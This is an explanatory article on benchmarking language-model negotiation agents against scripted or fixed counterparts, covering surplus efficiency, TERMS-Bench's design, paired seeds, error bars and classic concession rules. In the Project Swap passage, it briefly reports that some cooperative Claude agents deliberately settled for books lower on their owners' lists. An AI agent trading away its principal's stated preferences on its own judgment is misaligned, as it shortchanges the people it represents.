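# Fixed simulated counterparts for evaluating language-model negotiation agents

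## Why a negotiation score depends on who sits opposite

A fixed simulated counterpart is a program that plays the other side of a negotiation when an AI agent is tested, using the same decision rule against every agent. The agents run on large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each agent receives a role, such as buyer, a private price limit and the conversation so far, and replies with an offer and a message. Anyone ranking these agents has to choose who negotiates against them, and that choice matters a great deal because a negotiated price depends on both parties.

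### A sale with two limits

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 400 dollars for a used bicycle, and a buyer will pay no more than 600. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price that side would still accept. The prices from 400 to 600 form the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. If the seller needed at least 650, the zone would be empty and the right outcome would be no sale.

Say the two settle at 450. The buyer pays 150 less than the limit and the seller gets 50 more. These gains are the two sides' surpluses. They add up to 200, the width of the zone, and they would do so at any price inside it, so the price only settles how the two divide the 200. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, write this in the form that economists use. With *v* for the buyer's value, *c* for the seller's cost, *p* for the price, and *x* equal to 1 if they trade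 and 0 if they don't:

buyer's utility = *x* · (*v* − *p*)

seller's utility = *x* · (*p* − *c*)

If the two sides don't agree, both get zero, so a buyer who holds out for 410 and loses the sale does worse than one who pays 590. To compare sales of different sizes, a tester can use surplus efficiency, which is the agent's surplus divided by the width of the zone, with a failed but feasible deal counted as zero. At a price of 450, the buyer's surplus efficiency is 150/200, or 0.75, and the seller's is 0.25.

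The two sides also don't know each other's limits. They take turns, and each can accept the other's price, propose a different one or leave. In one conversation from Deng and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra played both parts, with a seller's cost of 1,000 dollars and a buyer's value of 1,100. The seller opened at 2,000 and came down to 1,500, while the buyer bid 1,000 and then 1,050. The seller could have accepted 1,050 at a profit, but in its private strategy note it cited the chance of a higher price as a reason to continue. It then asked for 1,200, which it could not have known was above the buyer's limit.

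### The same buyer, two sellers

Go back to the bicycle and let two simple programs take turns as the buyer. Both open at 410. The patient buyer adds 20 at each turn and the hasty buyer adds 40. Two sellers, each with the same limit of 400, speak first. The soft seller opens at 560 and drops 40 at a time; the hard seller opens at 580 and drops 10. Every program accepts as soon as the price on the table is at least as good as the one it was about to propose. The results, with the buyer's surplus efficiency in brackets, are these:

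| | Soft seller | Hard seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient buyer | 450 (0.75) | 520 (0.40) |
| Hasty buyer | 480 (0.60) | 540 (0.30) |

The patient buyer does better than the hasty buyer against either seller. But a tester who paired the patient buyer with the hard seller and the hasty buyer with the soft one would record 0.40 for the patient buyer and 0.60 for the hasty one, and would rank them in the wrong order.

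If each side is also limited to five offers, the patient buyer and the hard seller run out of time with 490 bid and 540 asked, so the patient buyer scores zero, while the hasty buyer still closes at 540. The patient buyer still outscores the hasty buyer against the soft seller. The buyers' ranking can therefore depend on which seller they both face, and a fair comparison against one seller may not carry over to other opponents.

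A raw score mixes the agent's skill with the counterpart's behaviour and with the scenario, which includes each side's limit, the deadline and who speaks first. Chance also affects the score if the seller draws its concessions at random, or if a language model words the same thought differently on two runs. The opening offer may have an especially large effect. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that when language models bargained over several attributes at once, opening offers shaped the final agreements far more than the value each side placed on the attributes.

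A ranking error much like the toy one can occur with real agents. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which a program plays the counterpart under several behavioural presets. One preset bargains hard and puts pressure into its messages, and another adds heavy random noise to its prices. In 100 ordinary feasible negotiations per preset, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 captured 0.578 of the zone from the hard bargainer and 0.694 from the noisy one, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 captured 0.455 and 0.596. Claude leads by roughly a tenth of the zone against each preset. But if Claude faced only the hard bargainer and GPT-5.4 only the noisy one, Claude's lead would disappear, because their scores would be 0.578 and 0.596, a difference well within the margin of error of about 0.05 on each figure.

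*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect with older models. Agents played landlord and tenant and negotiated issues such as the monthly rent, on a payoff scale where an even split of a purely competitive issue gives each side 0.5. In competitive games that ended in a deal, GPT-3.5 earned 0.68 against Cohere's Command, 0.57 against GPT-4 and 0.50 against Claude 2, so how strong a negotiator it appeared to be depended on its opponent.

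Whether a deal happens also depends on the partner. Claude 2 reached agreement in 88% of single-issue competitive games against a copy of itself, but in only 55% against other models. Google's chat-bison reached agreement more often against other models (49%) than against itself (35%). Playing a model against itself doesn't solve the problem either, because whatever one copy gains on a competitive issue, the other loses. The average payoff from completed deals is therefore 0.5, however well the model bargains.

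The best negotiating style may also depend on the counterpart. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a study, led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents did better than cold ones, and opponents routinely walked away from an agent with ruthless instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a market where employees sent Claude agents to trade books for them, agents told to be tough came out slightly ahead, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), and some of the more cooperative agents deliberately settled for books lower on their owners' lists so that everyone would get one. The goods and the instructions also differed between the two studies, so the counterparts may not explain the whole reversal. Still, it is what one would expect if toughness works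 against agents that yield but not against agents that walk away.

A mathematics problem has a fixed correct answer, which a grader can compare with the solver's answer however the solver approached the problem. In a negotiation, each move changes the next question, so a bid of 410 may bring a different reply from a bid of 500. Zhang and colleagues place negotiation partway between mathematics and open-ended writing. Anyone can check whether a deal happened and at what price, but no answer key gives the price a good negotiator would have reached, since that depends on what the counterpart would have accepted, and when. If the counterpart is itself a language model, they argue, nobody can write that key, and the outcome confounds the agent's competence with the counterpart's variability.

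### Who can sit opposite

Testers can choose from five kinds of counterpart, which differ in cost and in how well testers can predict their behavior.

| Counterpart | What it costs | How far the tester can know its behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic script: written rules, no chance | Almost nothing per negotiation | Completely; the same history always brings the same reply |
| Stochastic script: written rules with random draws | Almost nothing per negotiation, but more negotiations to average out the draws | Completely, as probabilities |
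| Frozen language model: one model, one version, one prompt | A model call at every turn, and reliance on continued access to that version | Only by running it many times |
| Other agents in the same test | Model calls on both sides, for every pairing | Only by running them, and the field changes with each new entrant |
| People | Recruitment, pay and time | Least; people differ, learn and tire, and nobody can replay them |

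Any of the options in the first three rows can serve as a fixed counterpart, because the tester can pair every agent with the same one. A script that uses a language model to write its messages costs somewhat more than the table indicates, but its decisions are just as easy to inspect.

Testing agents against one another quickly becomes expensive. Zhang and colleagues put 13 language models through 1,800 negotiations each, or 23,400 in all. Pairing every model with every other would make 78 pairs and, at 1,800 negotiations per pair, require 140,400 negotiations, with a model to pay for on both sides. Cost also limited Davidson and colleagues in 2024. They managed at least 25 runs for most models but only about 15 for GPT-4, and warned that outside researchers might find such testing prohibitively expensive. They suggested playing against cheaper models and extrapolating with Elo ratings,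 the system used to rank chess players. A tournament in which no model plays itself is also uneven, because every model except the strongest has to face the strongest.

Language models can also fail in negotiations for reasons unrelated to bargaining. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated freight market in which shippers and carriers haggled over prices and a matching procedure then paired them. One of their language models, deepseek-r1:70b, found a partner in only 2.5% of cases because its replies kept hitting a 90-second time limit on the team's workstation. If a benchmark used such a model as a counterpart, every agent facing it would score lower.

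Scripts avoid that, but the freight study also gives a good reason not to rely on them. An agent that had learned from isolated negotiations beat all eight rival carriers when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, it found a partner in 16% of negotiations, down from 62%. The study argues that one-to-one tests against a few fixed opponents can hide failures of this kind. This objection is sound for crowded markets but weaker for a sale between two parties with nobody else waiting, which is the setting TERMS-Bench covers.

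### How practice changed

Computer scientists have entered hand-written negotiating programs in a yearly contest since 2010. Language models allowed agents to negotiate in free conversation, and by 2024 the obvious test was to have two of them negotiate with each other. Davidson and colleagues played models against copies of themselves and against other models, while Deng and colleagues gave Gemini both roles. Davidson and colleagues also had every model play both sides and both starting positions, then averaged the results. This removes any advantage from the side or starting position, but the score still depends on the opponent's character. TERMS-Bench, from May 2026, goes further by specifying the counterpart's private characteristics, its payoffs and the probability of each of its actions, so the evaluator knows exactly what kind of opponent the agent faced.

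The older approach is still in use. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a new comparison in which five leading models bargained with one another. Results from different benchmarks remain hard to compare. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites a reproduction of an earlier multi-party benchmark, which raised the concern that scores can shift with the choice of model and the configuration of the surrounding software.

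### Who needs the scores

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators with suppliers, and the resulting terms are binding, as PYMNTS reported in July 2026. Such companies learn little from the share of negotiations that end in a deal. In TERMS-Bench, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini closed more than nine in ten feasible deals, yet their surplus efficiency ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. That difference is worth about 34 dollars on the bicycle, and it adds up over thousands of supply contracts.

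Delay also costs money. In the simulated procurement talks of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of language models agreed 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for theoretically rational bargainers. After the cost of delay was included, the models kept 66% of the available surplus, compared with 96% for the rational benchmark. Both models in a pair contribute to the delay, so a firm that plans to deploy only one of them would want to know how much delay to expect with its own suppliers.

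Consumers may soon be in the same position. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models sales in which the seller delegates pricing to one algorithm and the buyer delegates search, negotiation and acceptance to another. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested a similar arrangement in a week-long classified market for employees in its San Francisco office, where Claude agents did the buying and selling, partly to see whether stronger models would have an advantage. Two of the four parallel runs mixed a larger Claude model with a smaller one, and participants learned only afterwards which had represented them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. When surveyed, 46% said they would pay for such a service. A customer who does pay will see the final price, but can't tell from that alone whether the agent negotiated well or the seller conceded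 easily.

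## What is held fixed, and what the comparison then shows

A fixed counterpart follows the same rule against every agent, but its offers will usually differ between agents because it reacts to what each one does.

In another version of the bicycle example, the seller's limit is still 400 dollars and it opens at 560. After each bid, it lowers its price by 40 dollars minus half of the buyer's latest raise, so it concedes less to a buyer who raises bids quickly. A patient buyer and a hasty buyer both start at 410. Neither has raised a bid yet, so the seller offers both 520. The patient buyer then bids 430, a raise of 20, and the seller comes down 30 to 490. The hasty buyer bids 450, a raise of 40, and the seller comes down only 20, to 500. Both buyers faced the same program with the same limit, although the transcripts could suggest that the hasty buyer had a tougher opponent.

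Fixing the seller's offers by replaying a recording would be a poor test of bargaining. If the offers were always 560, 520, 490 and then 460, whatever the buyer did, a buyer could bid 410 every time and wait for the lowest price. The recording also can't show whether the seller would have accepted 470 if nobody bid 470 in the original session.

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues model the counterpart's next move as a random draw from π_B( · | *t*, *h*), where *t* is the counterpart's hidden type and *h* is the history of the negotiation so far. The type consists of the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Every agent faces the same function π_B, but the history differs between agents because each agent's own moves make up half of it.

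### What a gap between two agents shows

Let μ be the distribution from which the tester draws scenarios, and let π be the agent's own policy. The agent's expected utility depends on all three:

U(π) = E[agent's utility, given μ, π_B and π]

When the tester compares two agents' expected utilities, μ and π_B are the same for both. Only π differs, so the agents themselves must have caused any gap. Medical trials need random assignment because a doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo from the same starting point, but a tester can reset the simulated seller and start again with the next agent.

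"The agent" here includes the language model, the prompt, and the software that passes offers back and forth (the wrapper). In TERMS-Bench, the wrapper shows the model the last six rounds and prompts it for a structured reply with a decision, a price and a message. It moves any price outside the public bounds back inside them. When it can't read a reply at all, it accepts the standing offer if that is at least as good as no deal, and otherwise offers the agent's reservation price. If a model often garbled its replies, its score would therefore partly reflect the wrapper's decisions. None of the ten models in the benchmark's breakdown of rule violations triggered this fallback, so it didn't affect their scores.

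The choice of settings matters more. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and, where available, the highest reasoning effort. GPT-4o-mini has no such setting and scored 0.189, while every other model scored above 0.5. The gap is real and the agent caused it, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of missing reasoning from that of a weaker underlying model. The models also ran through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to whichever company is hosting a model and may switch to a cheaper host. The benchmark therefore compares thirteen models as OpenRouter served them, with one prompt and one wrapper. For a company planning to use a different prompt, the ranking is a good first guess.

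### A ranking holds for a particular mix of counterparts

The argument above keeps μ constant, and the result depends on which μ the tester picked. Suppose a hard bargainer earns 70 on average from conciliatory counterparts and 20 from aggressive ones, while a soft bargainer earns 50 and 45. If a share *q* of counterparts is conciliatory and the rest are aggressive, their averages are:

hard: 70*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 50*q*

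soft: 50*q* + 45(1 − *q*) = 45 + 5*q*

The hard bargainer scores higher only if 45*q* is more than 25, that is, if the conciliatory share of counterparts, *q*, is more than 5/9, or about 56%. The soft bargainer leads 47.5 to 45 with an even split, and the hard bargainer leads 50 to 48 when 60% are conciliatory. Both rankings are correct, and the agents behave identically in both tests.

TERMS-Bench has to choose such a mix too. In five of its six behavioural presets, or families, the three stances are equally likely. In the sixth, meant as a stress test, 5% of counterparts are conciliatory, 15% neutral and 80% aggressive. Since the families have equal weight, about 29% of all counterparts should be conciliatory, 30% neutral and 41% aggressive. If the two imaginary bargainers did equally well against neutral counterparts, the soft one would win by about 1.7 points in each of the five balanced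 families, by 19 in the stress test and by about 4.6 overall. A firm whose suppliers are mostly conciliatory would be wrong to hire the soft bargainer on that basis. Zhang and colleagues say they wanted diagnostic control rather than "absolute realism", and they don't present their mix as a sample of real negotiators.

For some pairs of agents, the mix of counterpart families and scenario types hardly affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.4 by 0.10 to 0.16 of the zone in all twelve combinations of family and feasible scenario type, so no reweighting of those combinations could put GPT-5.4 ahead. For other pairs, the ranking depends more on the mix. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.618 overall, slightly above Qwen3.6-Plus at 0.604. Its lead was about 0.08 against the family that reacts strongly and reveals nothing in its language. Qwen led by about 0.04 against the family with noisy prices,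 though a gap of that size could be chance. A benchmark with more noisy sellers and fewer guarded ones might well have reversed the two agents' order.

Scenario difficulty has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues sorted the feasible negotiations into five bins of difficulty, giving most weight to how narrow the zone was and less to time pressure and stance. In the four easier bins, the model rankings correlated with the overall ranking at 0.92 to 0.96, where 1 means identical order. In the hardest bin, the correlation fell to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to fifth and GLM-5.1 dropped seven places, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B took the top two places. Each bin holds only a fraction of the data, so some of these changes are probably noise, but a buyer who mostly handles tight deals would want to check the hardest bin first.

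Another, cleaner test of how much the scenarios matter kept the counterpart's rule and replaced the invented prices with price histories for 831 Amazon products. The zone of possible agreement shrank from about a quarter of the public price range to about 1% of it, and the agents now had a reference price for the product. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.90. The order therefore mostly held despite the drastic change in prices, although GLM-5.1 fell from second to fifth and Qwen lost 0.11.

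### How TERMS-Bench draws its scenarios

The benchmark has three kinds of scenario, which Zhang and colleagues call regimes. In an *overlap* scenario a deal is possible. The generator draws a width *z* for the zone and a midpoint *m*, and Zhang and colleagues set the two limits symmetrically around it:

buyer's limit = *m* + *z*/2

seller's limit = *m* − *z*/2

If a zone has a midpoint of 50 and a width of 20, the buyer would pay up to 60 and the seller would take as little as 40. Prices span 100 units in this version, and half the zones are between about 17 and 32 units wide.

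An *urgency-shift* scenario uses the same limits but makes the counterpart more impatient. Urgency is a hidden number between 0 and 1 that doesn't enter anyone's payoff, and a more urgent counterpart accepts and concedes more readily. If an agent earns more here than in the overlap regime, the extra impatience must be the reason. The agent may not have noticed it, though, because an impatient seller concedes more to any agent.

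The main results cover only negotiations where the counterpart is in a hurry. Zhang and colleagues tried the reverse with three models. Their ranking didn't change, though Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.738 to 0.689 and Grok 4.20 from 0.614 to 0.595, while GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0.19.

In a *no-deal* scenario the generator swaps the signs, so the buyer's limit is *m* − *q*/2 and the seller's is *m* + *q*/2, for some gap *q*. With a midpoint of 50 and a gap of 20, the buyer can pay at most 40 and the seller needs at least 60. The agent isn't told which regime it is in, so it has to infer from the other side's offers that no price suits both. A small gap makes this harder, because the scenario then looks much like one with a narrow zone. Without no-deal scenarios, the evaluation would never penalize an agent for always closing at any price. The only false agreement was by Qwen3.6-Plus, in one negotiation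 out of 600.

### Why there are 1,800 negotiations

Each agent plays every combination of regime, family, role and opener 25 times:

3 regimes × 6 families × 2 roles × 2 openers × 25 = 1,800

Each pairing of a regime with a family has 100 negotiations, or episodes. Two of the three regimes allow a deal, so their 1,200 episodes count towards surplus efficiency. The other 600 test whether the agent walks away when no deal is possible.

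The two roles are buyer and seller, and the opener is whoever names the first price. An agent's role and whether it opens can both change the result substantially. The opener has to choose an anchor before seeing any offer, whereas the agent that speaks second sees a price before committing itself and can accept at once.

Reusing the same scenarios for every agent makes comparisons between agents fair, whatever the balance of roles. Balance matters for comparing the families and regimes with each other. If the generator flipped a coin for the opener, the counterpart could easily open 60 of 100 episodes with one family and only 40 with the next. An agent that did worse against the second family might then just be worse at opening. Fixing the number of episodes in each combination in advance, which statisticians call blocking, prevents this chance imbalance. It also leaves equal amounts of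 data for analyzing buyers or sellers alone.

The benchmark blocks on some factors, but its generator draws the counterpart's stance, urgency and the harshness of its opening at random. The numbers of aggressive and conciliatory sellers will therefore vary between groups of 25, though every agent faces the same mix.

### The same draws for every agent

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Zhang and colleagues compute each seed from the family, role, opener and episode number. The seeds don't depend on the agent, so all thirteen models get the same 1,800 scenarios in the same order. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers.

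It helps because some scenarios are generous to everyone. A wide zone with an impatient, conciliatory seller will flatter a weak agent and a strong one alike, and if both play that scenario, subtracting one score from the other removes much of the shared luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same practice for language-model tests in general. For agents A and B with scores on the same *n* scenarios, the variance of the average difference is:

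Var(A − B) = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / *n*

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of each agent's scores, and ρ is the correlation between the two agents' scores. If the agents played different scenarios, ρ would be zero, and so would the last term.

The published results allow a rough calculation. The 95% interval around Claude Opus 4.6's score is 0.014 either way with 1,200 feasible episodes, which implies a spread of about 0.25. Assume the same spread for both agents and a correlation of 0.5. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25² / 1,200), or 0.0102. With pairing it is √(0.25² / 1,200), or 0.0072. The variance halves, so pairing is worth as much as doubling the number of episodes, and costs nothing. (Miller's own worked example with a correlation of 0.5 gives a reduction of one third, but that is a slip. His formula gives one half.)

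Zhang and colleagues draw the hidden quantities once and reuse them in all three regimes, so each overlap episode has a sibling in the urgency-shift regime with the same zone width, stance and opening harshness. This lets the tester see what happens to one agent when only the urgency changes. But the 1,200 feasible episodes are 600 pairs of siblings, and they may contain less information than 1,200 independent ones. If one agent's lead over another in an episode has a correlation *r* with its lead in the sibling episode, the variance of its average lead is 1 + *r* times what it would be with independent episodes.

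| How the agents meet the scenarios | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin | Gap a test would find four times in five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different scenarios for each agent | 0.0102 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| Same scenarios, independent siblings | 0.0072 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Same scenarios, sibling correlation 0.5 | 0.0088 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| Same scenarios, identical siblings | 0.0102 | 0.020 | 0.029 |

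In the worst case, the overlap between siblings cancels the whole gain from pairing, though the truth is probably somewhere in the middle rows. Treating each pair of siblings as one unit, or cluster, when computing the standard error accounts for this overlap. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the proper standard error was about three times the naive one. The factor is at most √2 in TERMS-Bench because its clusters have only two members.

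These margins are wide enough to make parts of the leaderboard order uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 leads GLM-5.1 by 0.008, which is well within chance. GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 are within 0.009 of one another, so their order means very little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead of 0.017 over Grok would just about be significant in a paired test with independent siblings, but not in an unpaired test.

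Comparing every pair of models on a leaderboard raises the risk of finding false differences. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, so a test with a 5% error rate would produce about four false differences if all the models were equally good. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 78, which raises the margin for the paired comparison from 0.014 to about 0.025. With this margin, Claude Opus 4.6 is still ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (a gap of 0.034), but most adjacent models in the table can't be distinguished.

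By Miller's method, with the assumptions above, detecting a smaller gap of 0.02 four times in five would take about 1,230 feasible episodes. Detecting a gap of 0.01, which is two dollars on the bicycle, would take about 4,900.

Many evaluations omit this calculation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, notes that one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

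### How the draws drift apart

Sharing a seed makes the scenario identical, but the negotiations can still diverge. Suppose that in round three the program draws the number 0.42 to decide whether the seller accepts. One agent has bid 520, which this seller accepts with probability 0.50, so the deal closes because the draw is below 0.50. The other has bid 500, which the seller accepts with probability 0.35, so the negotiation continues. The program then draws random numbers for the second negotiation that it never needed for the first.

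Careless programming can make two negotiations with the same seed diverge further. If the simulator takes every random number from one list, a single extra draw in one negotiation shifts all the later ones, so the number that sets a price in one might decide an acceptance in the other. A designer can prevent this by assigning a separate number to each purpose in each round, such as acceptance in round four. The negotiation histories will still differ, so the same number can lead to different replies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that matched seeds "do not force identical trajectories".

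None of this biases the comparison, because each agent still faces the correct probabilities and its average is still an unbiased estimate of its expected utility. It does lower the correlation ρ, which reduces the benefit of pairing. A value of 0.5 may be optimistic for two agents with very different styles.

Pairing also can't remove real differences in how the counterpart's style affects each agent. With equal numbers of conciliatory and aggressive counterparts, the hard bargainer from the earlier example has a spread of 25 and the soft one a spread of 2.5. Their scores are perfectly correlated, since both do better against conciliatory counterparts. But pairing reduces the spread of the difference only from 25.1 to 22.5, because the hard bargainer wins by 20 against conciliatory counterparts and loses by 25 against aggressive ones. The tester needs many episodes here, and would do better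 to report results for the two kinds of counterpart separately.

### One run per negotiation

Zhang and colleagues ran each model once on each scenario at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next word. The same input should then give the same output, but a change of host or hardware can alter a reply, and one different word early in a negotiation may change everything after it. The counterpart's messages are another source of variation because a language model (GPT-5.2) words them. GPT-5.2 can't change the price, but the evaluated agent reads what it writes.

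Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise that matter here. Data noise comes from which questions the tester happened to draw, and prediction noise from the model giving different answers to the same question:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

With a single run per scenario, the margins in the table above already include run-to-run variation, provided that it affects each episode independently. If OpenRouter changed hosts halfway through a model's 1,800 episodes, many scores would shift together without widening the error bars. A single run per scenario also can't separate run-to-run variation from differences between scenarios. It therefore can't show whether an agent that lost a particular deal would lose it again, which matters to a developer who wants to study that failure and fix it.

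Wang compared models on tests with right and wrong answers and found that, at ordinary sampling temperatures, prediction noise (variation among a model's answers to the same question) was usually larger than data noise (variation from the choice of questions). On a set of 500 mathematics problems, data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise. Averaging several answers to each question therefore made the comparisons much more precise. It's unclear how well this applies to negotiation, where scores are fractions and the counterpart adds its own randomness.

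Even if it does carry over, repeated runs aren't the best way to rank negotiators. A mathematics test has a limited stock of problems, so a tester who wants more data has to repeat them, but a scenario generator can keep producing new ones. Suppose that half of the variance comes from the scenarios and half from the runs, and that the budget allows 1,200 negotiations. Running 1,200 scenarios once gives a standard error of 0.0072 for one agent's average, while running 300 scenarios four times gives 0.0114, because new scenarios average out both kinds of noise. So Zhang and colleagues made a sensible choice for the ranking, and a few hundred separate repeated runs would be enough to measure the prediction noise.

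Temperature 0 is harder to defend. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes what the test measures. A model that accepts a poor offer 60% of the time at its usual setting may accept it every time at temperature 0. If holding out would have earned more, the test understates the model's usual performance, and running more episodes will not correct that. Miller gives a true-or-false example in which the average score rises from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature drops to 0. In another, the average stays the same but the variance between questions triples, which defeats the purpose of lowering the temperature. The TERMS-Bench scores describe the models at temperature 0, and a company that runs its agent at a higher setting might get different results.

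### Removing luck from the score

Poker researchers have worked on this problem for longer, because cards add so much luck. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2015 match in which professional players beat the program Claudico by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Professionals consider that margin huge, but even after 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

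Computer poker has long used duplicate deals to reduce the effect of luck. Two programs play a hand, then swap seats and replay the same cards, so each gets the better hand once. Seeded episodes do much the same for negotiation agents, except that the agents take turns against a third party instead of playing each other. Duplicate deals work for programs because an operator can erase their memory of the first round, whereas a person would remember the cards.

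AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, corrects the score after the game. It needs the probabilities behind at least some of the random choices, and a rough estimate of how good each position is. A scripted counterpart supplies the probabilities exactly. Suppose the bicycle buyer bids 500, which would earn a surplus efficiency of 0.50. The tester knows that the seller accepts this bid with probability 0.4, and estimates that a buyer whom the seller refuses will end up with 0.35 on average. Before the draw, the position is worth:

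0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.41

If the seller accepts, the buyer was lucky by 0.09, and the tester subtracts that from the final score. If the seller refuses, the buyer was unlucky by 0.06, and the tester adds it back. On average the corrections cancel, since 0.4 × 0.09 equals 0.6 × 0.06, and they would cancel even if the estimate of 0.35 were badly wrong. A bad estimate removes less noise, but it doesn't favour any agent, and an agent can't raise its expected score by trying to exploit the correction.

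In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation per game from about 26 chips to 8, so a tester needs roughly a tenth as many hands. However, they knew the strategy of the player they were evaluating, whereas the tester in a negotiation benchmark knows the counterpart's strategy but not the agent's. One of their experiments with Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, is closer to that case. Using only the opponent's strategy and the odds of the cards, they reduced the standard deviation from 5.8 to 3.0. A similar reduction in TERMS-Bench would improve precision as much as running nearly four times as many episodes, although a negotiation may have less luck to remove. Zhang and colleagues use matched seeds instead, and the two methods could be combined.

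Testers can abuse this method by tuning the position estimates to the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, demonstrated this on the published hands of Pluribus, a poker program that played against professionals. With one set of estimates tuned on those hands, all fourteen players appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Players regard even 100 as immense, and they cannot all win, because one player's winnings come from the others. With other estimates, Kim and Sandholm could "prove" that a given player had won, or that the same player had lost. The guarantee that errors cancel holds only if the tester chooses the estimates before seeing the results. The designer of a negotiation benchmark can easily meet this condition by computing the value of each position from the counterpart's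 rules and publishing it before any agent plays.

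## How a scripted counterpart opens, concedes, accepts and leaves

A scripted counterpart needs a rule for every decision in a negotiation: what price to name first, how far to move after a refusal, when to accept and when to leave. Most of these rules date from the 1990s, when computer scientists wanted programs that could bargain for companies. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) built its rules around a process at British Telecom, in which several departments had to agree on terms before the company could quote a customer a price for a new network. A program acted for each department, and the programs negotiated fees, deadlines, quality and penalties.

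### Conceding by the clock

In the simplest rule, only time matters. A seller starts high and moves towards its limit as the deadline approaches:

ask at time *t* = limit + (1 − α(*t*)) · (highest ask − limit)

α(*t*) = *s* + (1 − *s*) · (*t*/*T*)^(1/β)

Here *T* is the deadline and α is the share of the distance to the limit that the seller has covered, which is *s* at the start and 1 at the deadline. The number β sets the shape of the curve. For a bicycle seller with a limit of 400 dollars, a highest ask of 600, *s* = 0 and ten rounds, the asks are:

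| Seller | Start | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.2 | 600 | 600 | 594 | 534 | 482 | 400 |
| β = 1 | 600 | 560 | 500 | 440 | 420 | 400 |
| β = 5 | 600 | 455 | 426 | 409 | 404 | 400 |

Negotiation researchers call the seller in the top row *Boulware*, because it holds out until the end, and the one in the bottom row a *conceder*. The same curves work with a resource other than time, such as the number of interested buyers. A seller with many interested buyers can concede more slowly.

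All three sellers end at 400, so a buyer who stalls for ten rounds and then accepts gets the entire zone of possible agreement, and a benchmark built on such a seller would mostly reward waiting. Faratin and colleagues note that Boulware bargaining assumes a narrow price range, which keeps the final drop small. Here the Boulware seller drops its price by 82 dollars in the last round alone.

### Conceding by imitation

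A seller can also copy the buyer. In one version, which the literature calls relative tit-for-tat, the seller lowers its price in the same proportion as the buyer has just raised the bid:

new ask = last ask · (buyer's previous bid / buyer's latest bid)

If the buyer opens at 300 and the seller at 600, the seller lowers its ask to 545 when the buyer raises its bid to 330. As the buyer bids 360, 390 and then 420, the seller drops to 500, 462 and then 429. A buyer that was about to bid 450 accepts 429.

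This rule keeps the seller from conceding without a concession in return, but it also keeps the product of the ask and the buyer's latest bid constant, which follows from a proof by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*. In this example the product is 180,000, so the two prices have to meet near its square root, 424, whether the buyer climbs quickly or slowly. A buyer who opened at 250 would push the seller down to its limit. Sierra and colleagues also point out that two agents that imitate each other might negotiate forever if neither has a deadline.

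Designers can blend the rules by taking a weighted average. If a time-based rule gives an asking price of 540 and an imitation rule gives 500, a seller that gives the time-based rule three times the weight asks 530. The weights can change during the negotiation, for instance shifting toward the time-based rule as the deadline gets closer.

### Accepting

Faratin and colleagues use the same acceptance test as the toy bicycle buyers and sellers, in which a negotiator accepts any offer at least as good as the one it was about to make. A seller following this test never turns down 500 and then asks for 490. They add that a negotiator gives up once its deadline has passed. Tim Baarslag and others later studied acceptance conditions in their own right, in 2014 work that Zhang and colleagues cite.

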